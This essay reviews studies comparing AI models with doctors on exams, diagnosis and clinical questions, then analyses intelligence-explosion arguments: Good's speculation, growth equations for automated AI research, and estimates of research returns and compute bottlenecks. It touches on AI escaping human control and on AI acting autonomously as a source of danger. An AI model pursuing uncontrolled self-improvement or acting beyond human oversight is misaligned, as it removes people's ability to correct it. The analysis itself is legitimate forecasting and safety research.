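An exam question usually comes with the relevant facts already selected. In Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT Out Scores Medical Students Complex Clinical Care Exam Questions*, a researcher named Strong says this makes multiple-choice questions "mostly information recall" and considers open-ended questions much harder. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which complaints to ignore, often before knowing what kind of problem the patient has.

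The US results show how far test-taking can differ from practising medicine. About 14 percent of the self-assessment questions referred to an image or graph, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not see, but it still answered about 70 percent of these questions correctly. One described a man with a long history of heartburn and included a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right answer from his history, which made one cause by far the most likely. That is sensible in an exam, but a doctor who never looked at such photographs would eventually miss a more serious condition.

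Nori and colleagues also left out the most realistic part of the licensing exam, the 13 computer simulations in its third step in which the candidate manages a patient's care as the case develops. The scores above cover only multiple-choice questions. The researchers see "a large gap" between doing well on exams and being used successfully in clinics, partly because language models can mix false statements into fluent and otherwise accurate text.

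GPT-4's strengths may have been mainly in factual knowledge. *Performance Comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Japanese Medical Residents in the General Medicine In-Training Examination* found that GPT-4 beat the average resident by 14.3 points overall and by 23.5 points in detailed knowledge of diseases. It scored 8.6 points below the average resident in medical interviewing and professionalism, although that difference could be due to chance. The exam tested even these skills with written questions, which are much easier to set than a test of whether someone can calm a frightened patient or notice that one is hiding something.

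When OpenAI released GPT-4, it claimed human-level performance on various professional and academic tests but described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The medical exam results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was a human-level doctor, and even weaker evidence that its successor would be a superhuman one.

### How much of the professional range one generation covered

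The improvement is still real. On the Toronto test, GPT-4 scored 25 points higher than GPT-3.5, and only 30.5 points separated the worst resident from the best. On the eye exam, GPT-4 scored 21 points higher. That is nearly two-thirds of the gap between junior doctors with no specialist training and experts, which takes a human doctor years of training to close.

GPT-4 also outperformed GPT-3.5 across many medical specialties. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 passed none of the exams, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184, and a January 2024 version passed 222. The June version's ability was uneven, as one would expect, and it failed every exam in orthodontics and several other dental specialties. Outside medicine, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and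 GPT-4 around the top tenth.

Few people seem to have expected this. Cohen said he and Katz were amazed when the model passed, and Nori and colleagues found GPT-4's scores especially surprising given that it could not see the images. Chess programs had taken 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and similarly slow progress in other games gave little reason to expect AI to cover so much of a professional range in a single generation of models.

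The exam results thus support a limited version of the "small step" reply. In jobs that depend on written knowledge that can be tested, AI may go from the level of a weak professional to that of a strong one within a single model generation. It might go from there to being clearly better than any doctor just as quickly, but GPT-4's scores could not establish that. The best evidence would have to come from later models and from work with patients.

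## Whether medical AI went on from human-level to superhuman

If GPT-4 was roughly level with practising doctors, and the next step was as short as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, AI should have clearly overtaken doctors by 2024 or 2025. The first model that might plausibly have done so was o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4. Researchers have since tested o1-preview and its successors on tasks much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is.

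### Diagnosing from written cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview on several sets of cases from earlier studies. The hardest were puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes to teach doctors. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78 percent of 143 cases, and its first choice was right in 52 percent. On 70 cases also given to GPT-4, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4. o1-preview did not do significantly worse on cases published after its training data ended, so memorisation probably explains little of its success.

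Two smaller sets allow a comparison with doctors who had their usual references, such as internet searches, and with doctors who could also consult GPT-4. The table gives median scores out of 100.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors with usual references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (six cases) | 97 | 92 | 76 | 74 |
| Treatment and other next steps (five cases) | 89 | 42 | 41 | 34 |

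On diagnosis, GPT-4 had already scored well above the doctors, which left o1-preview little room to improve. The diagnosis test had only six cases, so even o1-preview's lead over the doctors could be due to chance. On treatment, GPT-4 had scored only slightly higher than doctors using references, and o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4's score.

The 55-point gap between o1-preview and those doctors is the study's most striking result, but it comes from five cases, which graders marked against lists of points. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". An answer that mentions every option can collect more points than a short one without showing better judgement. AI's lead in the persuasion experiments similarly came mainly from making more claims.

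Brodeur and colleagues also used the real records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and two senior doctors each suggested diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other doctors scored the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from AI. The table shows how often o1 and each of the senior doctors gave an exact or very close diagnosis.

| Stage | o1 (%) | Doctor 1 (%) | Doctor 2 (%) |
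|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients on arrival but by only two at admission, when the two doctors were seven patients apart. A third doctor could easily have matched it at that stage. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, also points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

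*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The 2026 version, published in *Science*, dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract. The change was sensible, because the study mostly compared o1-preview with the average of whichever doctors took part, rather than with the best.

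### Deciding what to ask and which tests to order

In all these cases, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the findings. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested whether AI could decide for itself what it needed to know. Nori, who had also led the study of GPT-4 and the US licensing exam, worked with a team at Microsoft to turn 304 *New England Journal* cases into a kind of interview:

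1. The doctor or AI system receives two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing only what each request covers. If the real doctors never ordered a particular test, it makes up a plausible result.
3. The doctor or AI system commits to one diagnosis. Another language model marks this on a five-point scale, and a mark of four or five counts as correct.
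4. The software adds up what the consultations and tests would have cost.

Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 most recent cases. On average they got 20 percent right, and the best got 41 percent. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 49 percent, and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, scored 79 percent. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. With o3, it scored 80 percent and spent less on tests than the human doctors did. Its score rose to 85.5 percent when several panels worked on each case.

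The doctors had a serious handicap. Nori and colleagues forbade them to look anything up, because the answers were available online. The version of the study that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 included doctors with reference materials, as well as 325 cases of patients whom a hospital had admitted from its emergency department. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the main results:

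| | *New England Journal* cases (% correct) | Emergency admissions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| Doctors with reference materials | 36.1 | 46.8 |
| Doctors without them | 22 | |

Letting doctors use references closed less than a quarter of their gap with MAI-DxO on the journal cases. MAI-DxO's odds of a correct answer, the measure also used for the exam scores, were about nine times those of doctors with references on the journal cases and less than five times on the emergency admissions. So AI's advantage was smaller, though still large, on the cases closer to everyday hospital work.

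But the doctors were all generalists. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and that the study included neither. Nori and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master such a range of diseases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team instead. Their results show that AI has a wider command of medicine than an individual doctor, but not whether it can beat a kidney specialist on a kidney case.

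AI's progress on the journal cases seems to have slowed since it passed the doctors. Without Microsoft's panel, o3 scored 78.6 percent in the 2025 version of the study. GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent in the 2026 version, and Inc. Russia reports 72 percent for the newer GPT-5.5. The best result with the panel rose only from 85.5 to almost 87 percent. Details of the test may have changed between versions, so small differences mean little. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) paraphrases a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical ceiling. If that is right, this test, like the licensing exam, can no longer show how far AI has moved ahead.

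Nori and colleagues also could not measure how often AI finds disease where there is none, because none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. This gap matters for ordinary medicine. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and an AI system finds all 10 but wrongly suspects 5 percent of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms, most of which would lead to further tests. There is some reason to worry about this, because o3 on its own spent an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors.

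### Answering open-ended questions

Much medical work has no single correct answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) therefore uses rubrics, which list what a good reply should include or avoid. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors across 60 countries, and it covers 5,000 health conversations. The best models doubled their average score within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

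A successor, HealthBench Professional, offers a much fairer comparison with doctors than Microsoft's first study did. Its 525 tasks are based on clinicians' professional queries. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had doctors from the relevant specialty answer all of them, with unlimited time and access to the web. The best system was ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for medical professionals. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026) lists its score as 59. GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1 and GPT-5 scored 46.2. The doctors scored lower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 43.8.

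The choice of tasks makes this lead more impressive. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the tasks came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

The grading is less reassuring. Onyeije (2026) notes that GPT-5.4, the model behind the winning system, also graded the answers, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own. Length can also influence automated grading (*InclusionMed*, 2026), so the scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. OpenAI built both the test and the best-scoring system, so an independent test with human graders would be valuable.

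### When members of the public use the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as though they were facing them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any other method. Most of that group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

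The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full descriptions directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models were worse at deciding how urgently the patient needed care, choosing correctly 56.3 percent of the time on their own. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

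The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions people listed in their final answers were hardly more accurate.

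Small differences in wording could be dangerous. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models simulating patients. The results were better, but only weakly related to those with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's simulation, in which a language model answers every question promptly and in clinical language. In one case, MAI-DxO reached the diagnosis by asking whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. The simulated patient confirmed this, but a real patient might have lied.

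The three models in Bean and colleagues' study are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing information. But better medical knowledge alone would have made little difference, because the models already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given all the facts.

### When doctors use the models

Even doctors may not always make full use of AI's advice. In *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the journalist Cohen describes two Stanford-led studies with different results. In the first, a chatbot diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did, even when the doctors could consult it. In the second, on treatment, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone and better than doctors with only conventional references.

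The second result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the chatbot, GPT-4, was only slightly better than the doctors who matched it (the treatment scores of 41 and 42 in the first table above come from this study). Nobody knows whether doctors would do as well as o1-preview if they could consult it. They might reject its advice where it differed most from their own opinion.

Evidence from patient care is only beginning to arrive. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. In October 2026 *The Lancet* published a study of AMIE, a conversational system from Google, in real urgent-care visits. According to Inc. Russia, doctors watched the conversations live, so the study tested AMIE under doctors' supervision rather than on its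 own. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital by comparing its recommendations with doctors' decisions while patients receive their usual care.

Research also lags behind the technology. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that AMIE and another medical system, MIRA, ran on models that newer ones had surpassed by the time the studies appeared in 2026. A disappointing trial result may therefore not reflect what the best AI can do by the time doctors read it. But even an excellent diagnosis may not help much. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of a New York hospital group, says it is still an open question how to introduce such a model "in ways that actually improve care".

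### Where AI has not clearly passed doctors

An important skill in emergency medicine is remembering to consider diseases that are too dangerous to miss. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's median score for listing these diseases on 18 teaching cases was 92 percent, with no significant difference between it and GPT-4, senior doctors or residents. On nearly the same cases, o1-preview received a perfect mark for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 times for senior doctors. A model can evidently explain its reasoning far more thoroughly than a doctor without being demonstrably safer.

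A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, as described by M3 Global Research, found that models also tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when the facts were uncertain. This is somewhat at odds with the emergency results, in which AI's lead was largest when there was least information. But the emergency test rewarded good guesses, and a doctor who has made a good guess still needs to keep looking for signs that it is wrong.

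Images are another weak point for general-purpose models. Brodeur and colleagues tested only text, and cite evidence that current models reason less well about other information, such as medical scans or how distressed a patient sounds. Specialised programs can do much better. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which AI read chest X-rays more accurately than radiologists, who did no better with its help. It is therefore hard to give a single date when AI passed doctors in radiology as a whole.

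Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, told KIOS that AI would probably have done less well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. Doctors treating such a patient have to track many changes and revise their plans repeatedly, which a single diagnosis does not test.

### How long the step took

The dates below are the release dates of the models that reached each level. Tests often came a year or more later, and an earlier model might have done as well if someone had tested it.

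| Task | Level with doctors | Clearly ahead of typical doctors | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a complete written case | 2023 (GPT-4) | September 2024 (o1-preview) | Fairly good, but text only |
| Choosing treatment in written cases | 2023 (GPT-4) | September 2024 (o1-preview) | Weak: five cases |
| Second opinions from emergency records | 2024 (o1) | 2024 (o1), before admission only | Moderate: real records, but two doctors |
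| Diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests | 2024 (GPT-4o) | 2025 (o3) | Moderate: large lead, but simulated patients and no specialists |
| Answering clinicians' questions | 2025 (GPT-5) | 2026 (ChatGPT for Clinicians) | Moderate: strong human comparison, but OpenAI ran the test |
| Listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss | 2023 (GPT-4) | Not shown | Weak: 18 cases |
| Interpreting images, for general-purpose models | Not shown | Not shown | Weak: few direct comparisons |
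| Helping the public judge symptoms | Not shown | Not shown | Strong trial, but older models and no comparison with doctors |
| Improving diagnosis in clinics | Not shown | Not shown | Weak: few trials |

In reasoning about written cases, AI went from roughly level with doctors to clearly ahead of typical ones in one to two years, about as long as the previous step had taken. Anyone who predicted this in 2023 from the exam results was right, and it was a mistake to expect AI to spend decades within the medical range, as it had within the human range in chess.

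Superhuman is a higher standard than outperforming typical doctors. AI has the strongest claim to meeting it in diagnosing rare and varied diseases, where the best of the 21 doctors Microsoft tested scored about half as much as o3. But that doctor worked without references, and the best specialists have not been tested. AI may already be superhuman at several of these tasks, but the studies so far could not prove it.

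AI has yet to show a comparable lead with real patients. Besides the diagnosis, a patient's recovery depends on someone reporting the symptoms, recognising good advice, acting on it, and having access to a treatment that works. A superhuman diagnosis leaves these other steps unchanged, and even a perfect one may change nothing where no effective treatment exists.

The slow improvement in patients' results offers only limited reassurance about superhuman AI, because it is a poor guide to how quickly AI could become dangerous when it acts for itself. Much of what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' study happened because the model relied on a person to give it the facts, and a person then made the decision. An AI system that gathered its own information and acted on its own conclusions would avoid those particular problems.

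## How AI that does AI research could shorten the step

People did most of the research behind the progress described so far, whether it took 49 years, as in chess, or a year or two, as in reasoning about written medical cases. Those times show how fast human researchers can improve AI. If AI took over the research and did it much faster, it could quickly cross even a very wide range of human ability.

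### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made this case in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity* quotes his prediction that such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

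Good was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that his argument starts with a machine already far better than any person. Such a machine would exist only at the end of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the argument doesn't show that the step itself would be quick. For the step to be quick, AI that was merely as good as human researchers would have to speed up AI research a great deal.

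The word "unquestionably" is also too strong. A machine that can design a better machine might make it only slightly better. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more intelligent an AI would become by using its intelligence to improve itself. He suggests that if the gains were small, people might be able to build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, yet millions of copies would achieve little more than one because the easy discoveries had already been made.

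Yudkowsky compares this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average below 1, it would have died out. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium, but the example shows that a self-sustaining process can grow slowly or extremely fast.

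### The software version

Chan and colleagues set out a version in September 2026 in which AI needs only to match human researchers at the start. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Those systems enlarge the workforce again, because they can do more of the work, do it faster or run in greater numbers. Chan and colleagues call the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

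Other technologies also help to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, but the engineers still do much of the work. AI could do a growing share of building its successors, and eventually perhaps all of it.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, which includes training data and research methods as well as code. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it has one, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Software can also improve quickly. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the number of AI systems doing research grew at those rates, it would increase a hundredfold in between eight months and just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States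 took seven decades to grow that much. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in price, though, so a hundredfold increase from better software alone would probably take longer.

AI might be able to do AI research before it can do most other work. The research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know in detail how their own staff do it. They also have a strong commercial reason to automate it. The loop could therefore be well under way by the time AI reached human level more generally. The interval in premise 3 would then begin with AI already improving faster than it does today.

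AI does not yet seem to speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability makes AI research about 9 percent more productive, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require a 15 percent gain per point.

### The growth equation

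The workforce would grow as AI improved, but new ideas would also become harder to find. Economists have an equation for this contest, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
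- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A reduces its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

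Now suppose that AI does all the research:

1. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers. If each one comes to need half as much, the company can run twice as many, so L = C × A.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).
4. If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is smaller.

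Researchers usually express this condition as the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise generally differ, so an estimate of one is not an estimate of the other.

The threshold is 1 because doubling A provides twice as many researchers, while keeping the growth rate steady through that doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as many. At r = 1.5 that is about 1.6 times, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.67 it is about 2.8 times, so progress slows.

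### A worked example

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which makes r = 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the next three take about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 16.6 doublings, and the time this takes is:

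4 × (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 28 months

The next table compares this with two other cases that also start with a four-month doubling. At r = 1, λ and β are equal. At r = 0.67, the example's values of λ and β are swapped.

| Doublings of A | Total increase in A | Months at r = 1.5 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 23 | 40 | 81 |
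| 15 | About 33,000-fold | 27 | 60 | 188 |

Suppose superhuman AI would arrive after fifteen more doublings, which would take five years at a steady pace. It would arrive in a little over two years if r were 1.5, and in almost sixteen if r were 0.67. Nobody knows how many doublings it would really take, but the same amount of progress could take very different lengths of time depending on r, even with AI doing all the research.

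AI keeps improving even when r is below 1, which people sometimes describe as "fizzling out". In the slowest column, it becomes about a thousand times as efficient in under seven years.

At r = 1.5, most of the acceleration comes late. A doubles about 3.5 times in the first year, compared with three times at a steady pace, a difference that people could easily miss, especially from outside the company. The pace would take more than a year to double. If governments waited for clear evidence of an explosion before responding, they could lose much of the time available.

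The equation cannot hold indefinitely. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into the first 31 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. A company cannot make each turn of the loop arbitrarily short, and AI may reach a limit on how efficient it can be. In the example, the pace reaches ten times its starting level only once AI is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start, and r might fall below 1 well before then.

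### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), they compared growth in the number of research papers with the rate at which new methods had reduced the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Roughly, if efficiency grows 1.5 times as fast as research effort, r is 1.5.

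Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the ranges are wide. Their model gives a 90 percent probability that r for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

The data are weaker than these precise-looking figures suggest. A count of papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that helped improve them. For instance, many language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. The measure of efficiency is a single average growth rate for each field, so it cannot show whether progress became easier or harder over time.

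Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, so they estimate that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, so r is about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1. Including university research would probably raise r, because it seems to have grown more slowly than OpenAI's research.

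All of these estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Chan and colleagues point out that some new methods work well only with a lot of computation, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. The estimates of r would then be too high for a loop running on a fixed amount of hardware. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need as large a share of research resources as they do now, r falls by two-thirds and every estimate drops below 1. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to use tools, and including these could raise r.

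These estimates are too uncertain to show that an explosion would happen, but they do show that diminishing returns alone don't rule one out.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how much progress would speed up if AI did all AI research and the central estimates were right. They average the estimates from the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software alone now takes to double training efficiency. Each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

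This calculation reaches a tenfold pace sooner than the worked example, even though its r is lower. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how strongly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 here and 0.2 in the example. That difference is much harder to estimate than r. Ho and Whitfill say that the available data do not determine λ and β separately, and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the pace of progress. The next table shows the results for lower values of λ, with r and the first doubling unchanged.

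| λ | β | Months until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 |

With a more realistic λ, the year and a half becomes two or three years, which is still short compared with the time it usually takes to negotiate a treaty or set up a new regulator.

The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace. A company that automated all its research might suddenly have a thousand times as many researchers, and the equation with λ = 0.6 implies that progress would immediately become about 63 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill don't trust the equation in such extreme cases. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much work can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many excellent researchers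 could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

The 17 months would begin only once AI did all the research. Before then, AI would do a growing share of the work, which could give people more warning. But some of the acceleration would also happen during this earlier period, and AI might already be superhuman at many tasks by the end of it.

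### More researchers or better ones

The equation describes a growing amount of research labour. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but they are no cleverer. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

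A can also stand for training efficiency. The same computing power would then produce a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one. But to keep the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling A produces a system that does the work of twice as many researchers, which they admit is questionable.

A better treatment of intelligence could move the result either way. One brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not, in which case the equation understates the value of cleverer AI. Similarly, Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent if that helped more. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower if A measured intelligence.

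Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to address part of this problem. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, so in his model greater numbers can't always make up for a lack of ability. The model defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power.

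An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, huge numbers of automated researchers would be waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI could not do. If only capability improved, the same computing power would have to cover more tasks, leaving less for each. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and the lower of the two has to exceed 1.

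He estimates the return for capability from the growth of METR's time horizon, and the return for efficiency mainly from earlier studies.

| Kind of improvement | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of cases. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion it predicts, so this figure is not a forecast. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. An explosion never happened when efficiency progress was among the slowest fifth of the values he tried, but happened 85 percent of the time when it was among the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ about tenfold, so better measurements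 from AI companies could settle much of the disagreement.

Tadepalli's capability measure still counts tasks that human researchers already do, so it doesn't cover AI thinking of things that people never would. A labour explosion could turn human-level researchers into a collective superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense. To produce individual systems much cleverer than people, those researchers would have to discover how to build them. They could probably do that research much faster than people could, but nobody knows how much is needed.

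The resulting AI might also be much better at some tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could become very good at improving AI without improving nearly as much at other valuable work. One reason to expect this, according to Ord, is that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even unlimited computing power might not help as much where no such check exists. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers and AI researchers well before superhuman generals or politicians.

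## What could slow the step

The growth equation includes only researchers as an input, but AI research also needs computing power, data and time, and AI may be unable to do some of the work. Chan and colleagues list these among the frictions that could prevent an intelligence explosion, along with diminishing returns, which r already measures. A shortage of computing power for experiments might stop progress from accelerating at all, whereas a minimum length for training runs would only limit its speed.

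### Computing power for experiments

Someone with an idea for improving AI usually has to test it by training a model. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more hardware, most of their ideas would have to wait for a free machine. The extra researchers could still help by choosing experiments more carefully or designing cheaper ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, with equal weight on computing power (K) and researchers (L), research effort is:

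(½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |
| 1 | About 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Twofold |
| 0 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and hardware is below 1, fixed hardware limits how much adding researchers can increase research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double it.

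Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can easily replace researchers.

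But an experiment that was large enough to improve GPT-2 may have been too small to reveal anything useful about GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. This time the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without more experiments.

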